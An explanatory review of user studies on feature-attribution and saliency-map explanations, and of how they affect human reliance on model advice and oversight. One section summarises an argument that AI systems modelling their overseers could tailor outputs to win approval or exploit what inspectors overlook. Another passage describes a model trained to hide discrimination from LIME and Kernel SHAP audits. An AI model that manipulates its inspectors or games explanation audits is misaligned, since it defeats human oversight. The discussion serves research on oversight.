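# User Studies of Machine-Learning Explanations That Ignore the Reader, and Their Effect on Human Decisions

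## What the experiments compare and measure

People use predictions from machine-learning models to make decisions for which they remain responsible. For example, a loan officer decides whether to lend after a model predicts that an applicant will default, and a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy after a model marks a scan as suspicious. The person usually cannot see how the model reached its prediction, so developers often attach an explanation. One common kind, called feature attribution, gives each input feature, such as the applicant's income or a word in a text, a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. Software can display these scores as highlighting on a text or an image, which is called a saliency map. Many experiments test what people do with such explanations, and mainly whether they make better decisions with them than without.

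Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, represent an explanation as a function of the features of the case and the model's prediction. Such an explanation is audience-agnostic, meaning that it depends only on the model and the input and is the same for every reader. For example, suppose a program predicts that a beer review is favourable and highlights the words that contributed most to that prediction. A brewer and a teetotaller would see the same words highlighted.

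A user model represents what a reader knows, believes or will infer, and a program uses it to produce explanations for that reader. The beer program would have one if it recorded a reader's past mistakes, estimated from them that this reader tends to miss sarcasm, and highlighted a sarcastic closing line for that reader only.

An explanation can vary from case to case without using a user model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested what they called adaptive explanations, which highlighted the evidence for one answer when the model's confidence was high and for both answers when it was low. The switch depended on the model's confidence, so everyone who read a given review in that condition saw the same highlights.

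Plans for human oversight often rely on explanations. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* how researchers and policymakers have often recommended keeping a person in the loop in lending, hiring and healthcare to catch the model's failures. That plan works only if the person can tell good advice from bad, which the explanation is meant to help them do. Guo and colleagues also list regulatory compliance among the uses of explanations. If people with explanations turn out to be no better at catching errors, an organisation could meet a requirement to explain decisions and still have weak oversight.

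### Four conditions

The beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, a convenient template, had crowdworkers each judge fifty reviews as positive or negative. The researchers chose reviews so that the model was right on 84% of them, close to people's unaided accuracy, and randomly assigned each participant to a condition.

These experiments have up to four conditions. Two are baselines. In one, people decide alone. In the other, called "AI alone", researchers score the model's answers on the same cases, and no person makes a decision. In the condition called "AI-only advice", people see the model's prediction, sometimes with its confidence, but no explanation. In the remaining condition, they see the explanation as well.

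To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment must compare AI advice with an explanation to AI advice without one. If people who get advice and highlights beat people working alone, the gain mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of the highlights. Even participants who ignored the highlights would improve if they copied a model more accurate than they were. In one of the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulated in 2021, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with assistance, while the model alone scored 87.0%. That 23.5-point rise does not show that the explanations helped, and using the model without people would have been more accurate.

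When both conditions use the same cases, advice and displayed confidence, and participants are randomly assigned to see the highlights or not, the remaining difference is the effect of the highlights. Guo and colleagues call the causal effect of giving an explanation to human decision-makers its behavioral value. The measured benefit depends on the baseline. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI means explainable AI), pooled the experiments and found that explained advice was associated with higher performance than no support, but with only small gains over AI-only advice.

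Whether the AI-only condition shows the model's confidence also matters. Bansal and colleagues included it, reasoning that most models can produce a confidence score that tracks their chance of error and that people can decide better when they see the uncertainty. Without it, an explanation might beat the bare prediction just by giving people a sense of how sure the model is, which a single number could do more simply. The score has to match the real error rate. In the beer-review experiment it did not, so the researchers recalibrated the model's scores before showing them to anyone.

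Comparing results with those of the AI alone shows whether the person should be involved at all. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI using the standardised mean difference, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread of individual scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 on this scale. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A study with only the human baseline would have missed this shortfall and reported a success.

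Experiments also differ in when the advice arrives. In a concurrent design, people see the case and the advice together and decide once. In a sequential design, they commit to an answer, then see the advice, then may revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found the sequential design in 20 of them and the concurrent design in four, with some studies using both. The sequential design lets researchers observe people changing their minds, but it has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their initial guess, and that in many real settings nobody writes down an independent judgement before the software offers its own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers also cannot infer reliance when a person's initial answer already matches the advice. The data look the same whether the person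 relied on the advice or ignored it.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is an attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often a person's final decision follows the AI's advice. Either can be high while the other is low. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A clerk who distrusts a system may still accept its answers because the queue is long. Raees and Papangelis add that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. A finding that explanations raise stated trust therefore doesn't show that people make different or better decisions.

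Whether people should rely on an AI's advice depends on whether the advice is correct, so researchers measure reliance separately for correct and incorrect advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the fraction of incorrect-advice cases in which the person's decision matches the AI's, and underreliance as the fraction of correct-advice cases in which it differs.

Both errors need measuring, but researchers have paid more attention to overreliance. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. A study that measures only overreliance can miss a higher rate of underreliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with help from AI systems, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had initially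 got right.

Overreliance percentages from different papers are often not comparable, because the papers use different denominators. One formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides the number of right initial answers that people abandoned for wrong advice by the number of cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. This formula doesn't count someone who was wrong from the start and then received the same wrong answer from the AI, but the definition in *From Text to Trust* does. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) separates all eight combinations of right and wrong for the initial judgement, the advice and the final decision. It calls this case "detrimental reliance" and reserves "detrimental over-reliance" for a right answer abandoned for wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues use "overreliance" to mean an overall acceptance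 rate higher than the model's accuracy. The simple definition, following the AI's advice when it is wrong, is the most useful one for oversight, because it covers every model error that the person failed to stop.

People can also overrely on an AI for different reasons. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish false beliefs about how often the AI is right from poor decisions based on the information available in a particular case. Someone who thinks a 70%-accurate model is nearly infallible will follow it too often, and telling them its track record might be enough to fix that. But a person who knows the track record and still cannot pick out the bad recommendations needs help judging individual cases, which explanations of single predictions ought to provide.

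Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. Complementary performance, which some papers call synergy, means that human and AI together do better than either alone. Campagner and colleagues require the final decisions to be correct more often than both the AI's answers and the human's unaided judgements. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the person improve on the AI, so a team could pass their test and still do worse than the person would have done without the software.

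Complementary performance is possible even when people miss some of the AI's errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of a legal task, people working with an AI assistant generally did better than either the assistant alone or unassisted reviewers. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. The gains from correct advice outweighed those losses.

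### How accuracy can stay level while overreliance grows

When a task has two options, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer, and a short formula connects reliance to accuracy. Let p be the AI's accuracy and read the vertical bar as "given that":

team accuracy = p × P(accept | AI right) + (1 − p) × P(reject | AI wrong)

The formula adds the probabilities of the two ways a person can reach a correct decision. Overreliance is one minus the last probability in the formula, and underreliance is one minus P(accept | AI right).

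Take a hypothetical model with p = 0.84. With AI-only advice, people accept right advice 95% of the time and reject wrong advice 60% of the time. Their accuracy is 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.894. Now add an explanation, and suppose it makes the advice more convincing across the board. Acceptance of right advice rises to 97% and rejection of wrong advice falls to 50%. Accuracy becomes 0.84 × 0.97 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.895. In a thousand cases, rounded to whole decisions:

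| | AI-only advice | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 798 | 815 |
| Right advice, rejected | 42 | 25 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 96 | 80 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 64 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 894 | 895 |

In this invented example, the explanation raised the share of the model's errors that people accepted from 40% to 50%, but an experimenter who reported only accuracy would conclude that it did nothing. The invented figures are close to real ones. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, teams judging beer reviews reached an accuracy of 0.89 when shown only the model's confidence and 0.88 when explanations were added.

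The trade-off is so lopsided because the AI is right much more often than it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, each percentage-point increase in how often people accept its right advice offsets a drop of p / (1 − p) points in how often they reject its wrong advice. That is 5.25 points at p = 0.84 and 19 at p = 0.95. A loss of vigilance therefore affects average accuracy less when the model is better, which makes accuracy a poor measure of how well people oversee a good model.

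Accuracy can rise even when people have learned nothing about which advice to trust. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a person who cannot distinguish right advice from wrong and accepts a fixed share A of both. The formula then reduces to (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A, which increases with A as long as the model is right more than half the time. With p = 0.84, raising A from 60% to 90% raises accuracy from about 57% to 77%, but it also raises overreliance from 60% to 90%. Such a person's expected accuracy never exceeds the model's, which is another reason to report the AI-alone baseline. To beat the model, people have to override it wrongly less often than they override it rightly. Both columns of the table meet this condition, with 42 wrong overrides against 96 right ones in one column and 25 against 80 in the other.

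In small samples, a person can outperform the model by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a model is right on seven cases out of ten and a person accepts seven of its recommendations at random, the person will beat the model about 18% of the time. One participant's ten decisions are therefore weak evidence of complementary performance.

On a question with four answers, someone can reject wrong advice and still pick another wrong answer, so the formula's rejection term has to become the probability of a correct final answer when the AI is wrong. Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A missed disease and a needless biopsy rarely do the same harm, so Guo and colleagues evaluate explanations with a utility function that scores each combination of action and true state. If wrong advice tends to err in the more harmful direction, there would be a loss in utility even though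 the accuracy in the table stays level.

### The case for AI that does not model people

Some safety researchers have argued for AI that does not model people at all. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) is about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to handle almost any task, and does not object to user models in explanation software. But its main argument is directly relevant to explanations because it concerns how people check what a machine gives them.

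Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using a system to design a city's mass transit and having people inspect its proposals, which look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors is fair evidence of a good design. If the system also models what people approve of, it may have fitted the proposal to the inspectors' approval, which is all they have to go on. Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep the audit independent of the system for this reason. They compare the problem to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, whose score is then weaker evidence of what the student knows.

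Their other main worry is about bugs. If a bug made a system misbehave, the system could do more harm if it had a good psychological model of its overseers, because it could infer what they would overlook and how they would respond. They think the design of a system that models people is close to that of one that manipulates them.

The argument about inspectors also applies to people who read explanations. A program that can predict what a particular reader will find convincing can use that prediction to correct the reader's misunderstanding or to persuade the reader to accept a wrong answer. An audience-agnostic explanation at least cannot be targeted at a particular reader.

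Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, since a transit system, for example, exists to serve people. They also grant that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers, and that systems that model people may perform better. Leaving people out does not make the audit fully independent either, because developers who reject odd-looking outputs and try again are selecting for whatever passes inspection, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than optimisation inside the system. There was similar selection in the beer-review experiment, where Bansal and colleagues chose their pairing of model and attribution method because human judges had ranked its explanations highest among those tried. The highlights used no information about individual participants, but the judges' preferences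 influenced which highlights participants saw.

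## How feature attributions and saliency maps are computed without reference to a reader

Most feature attributions are post-hoc explanations, meaning a separate program produces them for an already trained model. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and a family based on gradients. They all need only the model, the case being explained and some settings chosen by a developer.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one for inputs close to a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, since it only has to feed in inputs and record the outputs.

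Suppose a classifier has rated a beer review favourable. LIME makes thousands of copies of the review, deletes random words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. With images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

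In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the review, and z′ records which words that copy still contains. The weight π(z) shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. L is the squared error weighted by π(z), so it is small when g behaves like f near this review. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to K words and to infinity beyond that, so the explanation never shows more than K words.

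The published LIME algorithm takes six inputs, none of which describes the reader: the classifier, the number of samples, the case to be explained, a simplified version of that case, a measure of closeness, and K, the number of features to include in the explanation.

Readers have to use their own knowledge to interpret a feature attribution. In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave weight to the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. A reader who recognises "Posting" as part of a message header can see that the classifier learned an accident of the data, but other readers see the same highlighted word and may learn nothing from it.

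### SHAP and a loan example

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player receives their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply the rule to predictions, with features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For a model with M features, the score of feature i is

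φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output from learning feature i next.

Take a hypothetical loan model that uses two features, income and debt, and gives each applicant an approval score between 0 and 1. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with income alone, 0.20 with debt alone and 0.60 with both. Two features can arrive in two orders:

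| Order | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Debt first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0.30 | 0 |

Income gets 0.30 and debt gets 0. Adding both to the starting value of 0.30 gives the actual output, 0.60, as the method guarantees. But debt lowered the expected output by 0.10 when income was unknown and raised it by 0.10 when income was known, and the two effects cancelled. A model could behave like this if it had learned that large debts usually signal repayment problems, except among high earners, whose debts are mostly mortgages that they repay.

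A lender who sees the zero might conclude that the model ignored debt, and so not check whether the debt figure is right. That would be a mistake if the bank approves scores above 0.55, because without the debt figure the expected score is 0.50 and the application fails. A novice, such as the applicant, might conclude that debt doesn't matter and take out another loan before applying. But the zero comes from comparing this applicant's debt with not knowing the debt, so it doesn't show what a larger debt would do.

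*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a study of 200 people, found that feature-importance explanations were easy to understand but exceptionally easy to over-interpret. Participants inferred things that the explanations did not contain, and were overconfident when they did. Specialists make similar mistakes. Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published applied papers have treated a feature's score as the amount the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit, which no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions.

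To correct their misreadings, the lender needs to see the two orders separately, and the applicant needs to know what the model would predict at a higher debt. SHAP produces the same zero for both because its only inputs are the model, the case and background data.

The program needs the background data because most models can't run with a feature missing. To find the expected score with only income known, it fills in values for debt, drawn either from all applicants or only from those with a similar income. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which income and debt rarely are. Suppose switching methods raised the income-only figure from 0.50 to 0.56 and left the other expected scores unchanged. Income's score would become 0.33 and debt's −0.03, so the applicant would see debt counting slightly against them, although neither the model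 nor the application had changed.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must sum to the output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. All three properties relate the scores to the model. The number of model evaluations needed to calculate the values exactly doubles with each added feature, so Lundberg and Lee also introduce Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values with a regression like LIME's but with different weights.

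Lundberg and Lee consulted people only to test the finished method, SHAP. They told crowdworkers short stories, such as one about three men whose joint winnings depended on the best score among them, and asked the crowdworkers to divide the credit. The answers agreed with SHAP much better than with two other attribution methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee used the most common answer from groups of 30 and 52 people, so the test supports SHAP as a match for typical intuitions about very simple models.

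### Gradient methods for images

A neural network's gradient measures how fast its output changes when one input, such as a pixel, changes slightly. The simplest saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. Such a map can miss important pixels because a network's output often levels off. Sarpong and Commey give the function 1 − e^(−5x) as an example. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output climbs from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the map would show x as nearly irrelevant.

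Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solves this problem by adding up gradients along a path. The program starts from a baseline, usually an all-black image, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the real image. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network, x the image, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The scores sum to the difference between the network's output on the image and on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 runs of the network to approximate the integral. The inputs are thus the network, the image, the baseline and the number of steps.

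Grad-CAM, another common method, produces a coarser map. It uses the gradients of the score for one target class, such as "dog", at the network's last convolutional layer (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). That layer holds many small grids, each recording where some learned pattern appears in the image. The program averages the gradient over each grid, adds the grids together, weighted by those averages, and sets negative values to zero. Its inputs are the network, the image and the target class.

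### The few assumptions about people

These methods do contain some assumptions about readers. LIME limits the number of features in an explanation to K because nobody can take in hundreds of weighted words. It uses words and image patches instead of the numerical codes a model may work with internally, on the assumption that people understand words and patches better. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline on the grounds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.

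All of these are assumptions about people in general. If a developer sets K, the length of LIME's list, to ten, every reader gets ten words. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that interpretability depends on the audience and that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they used a constant and left other values to future work. Choosing K for each reader would change only the length of the list. It would not help LIME leave out what a reader already knows or correct a reader's mistaken belief.

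Current advice on reporting attributions also leaves out the reader. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, including the model, the baseline, the treatment of missing features and the random seeds. The checklist is meant partly to help researchers decide whether an attribution suits the user's question, but no item covers who the user is.

Many of the same experiments also include counterfactual and example-based explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* describes counterfactual explanations as small changes to the input that would lead to a different output, and example-based explanations as comparable cases from the data. For the loan applicant, a counterfactual might be "with €4,000 more income, the score would pass the threshold", and an example-based explanation might show three similar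 past applicants. The counterfactual would answer the applicant's question better than a score of zero. But a program can compute either kind without a user model, so they too can be audience-agnostic.

### Faithfulness

Researchers mostly judge attributions by their faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's prediction. Faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model, so researchers can measure it without showing the explanation to anyone. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call this property correctness and treat its effect on human understanding as a separate question for experiments to settle. Faithfulness isn't enough to prevent misunderstanding. In the loan example, both readers drew a false conclusion from the zero for debt, even though SHAP's definition requires that value.

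An explanation can also look right without being faithful to the model. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a saliency map that highlights the boat will seem correct to a viewer but misrepresent how the model identifies boats.

One way to measure faithfulness is to remove features in order of their scores and see how quickly the prediction degrades. If the scores are right, removing the top features should degrade it most. But an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop for that reason alone. Another way is to build artificial data in which the researchers know which features matter, and check whether those features score highest. This assumes the model learned to use them. Baer and colleagues note that the two approaches can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

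Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits the artificial inputs LIME and Kernel SHAP generate. A developer trains a model to discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones. The resulting explanations do not reveal the discrimination, so an auditor who relied on them would pass the model.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed, as a minimum requirement, that a drastic change to a model should change its explanation. In their first test, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised them, with over 95% training accuracy. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and labels,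 so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients and produces crisp, attractive maps, failed because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signed scores lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as randomisation began, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

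Later work weakened the case against particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of images had confounded the test. When a picture holds a single centred object, a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, producing matching maps whatever the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks, because it picked out the relevant object for the trained network and gave a different map for the random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

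*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) also found that a method scores higher the more its maps change after randomisation. Two maps of pure noise differ about as much as maps can, so a useless method can score very well. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, although it had ranked below them in the sanity check.

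Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as one diagnostic among others and acknowledges these shortcomings. A poor result is therefore a reason to investigate a method, and a good result is weak evidence in its favor. The warning about visual inspection has held up better, since none of the later papers shows how to tell by looking at a map whether it depends on what the model learned.

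### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations, and 21 had encountered such disagreements. One recalled a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one explanation and against it according to another.

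Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that classified news articles, they took the 11 highest-scoring words from each method and counted, for each pair of methods, how many words had the same rank on both lists. For most pairs, fewer than 10% did. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score patches, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, score single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

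Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the disagreement between attribution methods arises because they compute different quantities, not because of error. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier given the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the actual case. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, since it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit, since the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Both results follow from the methods' definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one "somewhat subjective".

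*XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on German credit data and found coherent patterns for several features, including the length and size of the loan. Elsewhere, the methods sometimes disagreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) kept the method fixed and varied the model, and found that models that make the same predictions can get different SHAP scores.

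Small changes in how the data represent a case can also change its attribution scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and grouped one continuous feature, age, into bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but between 45% and 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, kept the same class while their SHAP scores changed substantially. LIME's scores changed less relative to their own noise, partly because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers reran it.

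Practitioners have no settled way to choose between attribution methods that disagree. In 86% of responses about resolving disagreements in a second study by Krishna and colleagues, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Knowing the reader's question would sometimes settle the choice. A rejected loan applicant may want a comparison with people who got the loan, while an auditor may want one with the average applicant. These two baselines give different sets of scores, both correct, but the developer has to pick a baseline before knowing who will read the result.

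## Whether people can predict a model from its explanations

Researchers often test what readers have understood from an explanation using forward simulation, in which people guess what the model will predict for a given input. A guess is right if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. For example, someone who has worked out that a classifier uses snow to tell wolves from huskies should answer "wolf" when shown a husky in the snow.

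Forward simulation became a common proxy for usefulness because it is objective and cheap. Researchers don't have to take people's word that they understood or know what an ideal explanation would look like, and crowdworkers can take the test without professional expertise. Baer and colleagues defend it as a minimal requirement, arguing that an explanation that doesn't help people predict the model in a controlled setting probably won't improve their decisions in practice.

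### Tests on text and tables

The test is easy to design badly. LIME's output includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the LIME explanation of a test case can see the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine four safeguards. They explained one set of cases and tested people on others. They measured how well people did with the same examples but no explanations. They chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, because people could otherwise score well by solving the problem themselves. And they required a guess on every case, so that a method whose explanations covered only a few inputs gained no advantage.

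They also ran a counterfactual test, in which people saw an input, the model's prediction and an explanation, and then guessed the prediction for an edited version of that input. The 32 participants, all undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 guesses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

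Of the five explanation methods, only LIME clearly helped across both kinds of test, and only on the census data. It raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average of 70.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, where people started at 62.7%, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 3.8, and none was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the only significant gain came from showing people a similar case from the data, which raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.5 points. Two of the twenty comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The intervals were also wide, so some of the other methods may have had moderate benefits that the study was too small to detect.

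A list of word scores can fail to show which edits will change a prediction. In one case, the model rated a review positive that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". An edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction flipped to negative. LIME's list included all three of the replaced words, but each had a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91. A reader relying on those weights would have expected the prediction to stay positive. After seeing explanations from the various methods, people got this case right 7 times out of 13.

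### Tests on images

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar images and the network's results on them, and half also saw saliency maps of those images. The maps raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. Showing the network's numerical scores had no significant effect.

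The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw maps, 84% of the features listed were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among those who did not. People who saw maps mentioned the background or colours less often. These may also affect a network's output but are harder to show as highlighted pixels.

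Participants in all conditions were poor at predicting the network's errors, which are the cases that someone overseeing a model most needs to anticipate. Their predictions were right for 79.4% of the photographs where the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those where it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% of those where it missed one. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. The breakdown by outcome is tentative, because Alqaraawi and colleagues did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included none where the network correctly reported no animal.

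Whether maps help depends heavily on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six attribution methods on three tasks, with about 240 participants for each task. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, guessed its predictions for seven new images without any explanation, and repeated this twice. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps computed from the image without using the model. This control matters because any colourful overlay might make people pay more attention.

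The table gives the average percentage of correct guesses over the three rounds for four of the eight groups.

| Maps shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Unrelated to the model | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Plain gradients | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

On huskies and wolves, where the model relied on the background, Grad-CAM improved people's predictions of the model the most. Plain gradients helped little there but scored highest on the leaves. On the foxes, none of the six methods did better than showing people no map.

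Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which part of an image influenced the model but not which feature of that part mattered. Readers can infer the feature when the map highlights snow, but when it highlights the ears of both species of fox, they still don't know whether the model responds to the ears' shape, width or something else. In support, the researchers found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Faithfulness scores did not explain the pattern, and if anything the more faithful methods were slightly less useful.

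People often fail to predict a model's choice even when they don't have to remember examples. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 small studies with 950 participants in total and kept the explanations on screen during the test. In one task, people saw four heatmaps for the same photograph, each explaining a different possible label, and picked the label they thought the model had chosen. The researchers hid the label names so that people could not answer by identifying the object. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people picked the model's choice 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. On everyday photographs, the figures were 48.0% and 35.6%.

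People could not reliably predict BagNet's choice of label from its heatmaps, which is more surprising because the heatmaps are an exact part of the model's calculation. BagNet, an image model, adds up the evidence in each label's heatmap and chooses the label with the highest total, so people only had to find the map with the most red. On birds, they succeeded 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong.

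### A model with its formula on display

If approximate explanations are the problem, showing people a simple model in full should help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). The 3,800 participants, all crowdworkers, estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

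The researchers varied two things: whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people saw its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

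People first practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were deliberately tricky. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model predicts a price of $1,516,000 for it, which is $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom.

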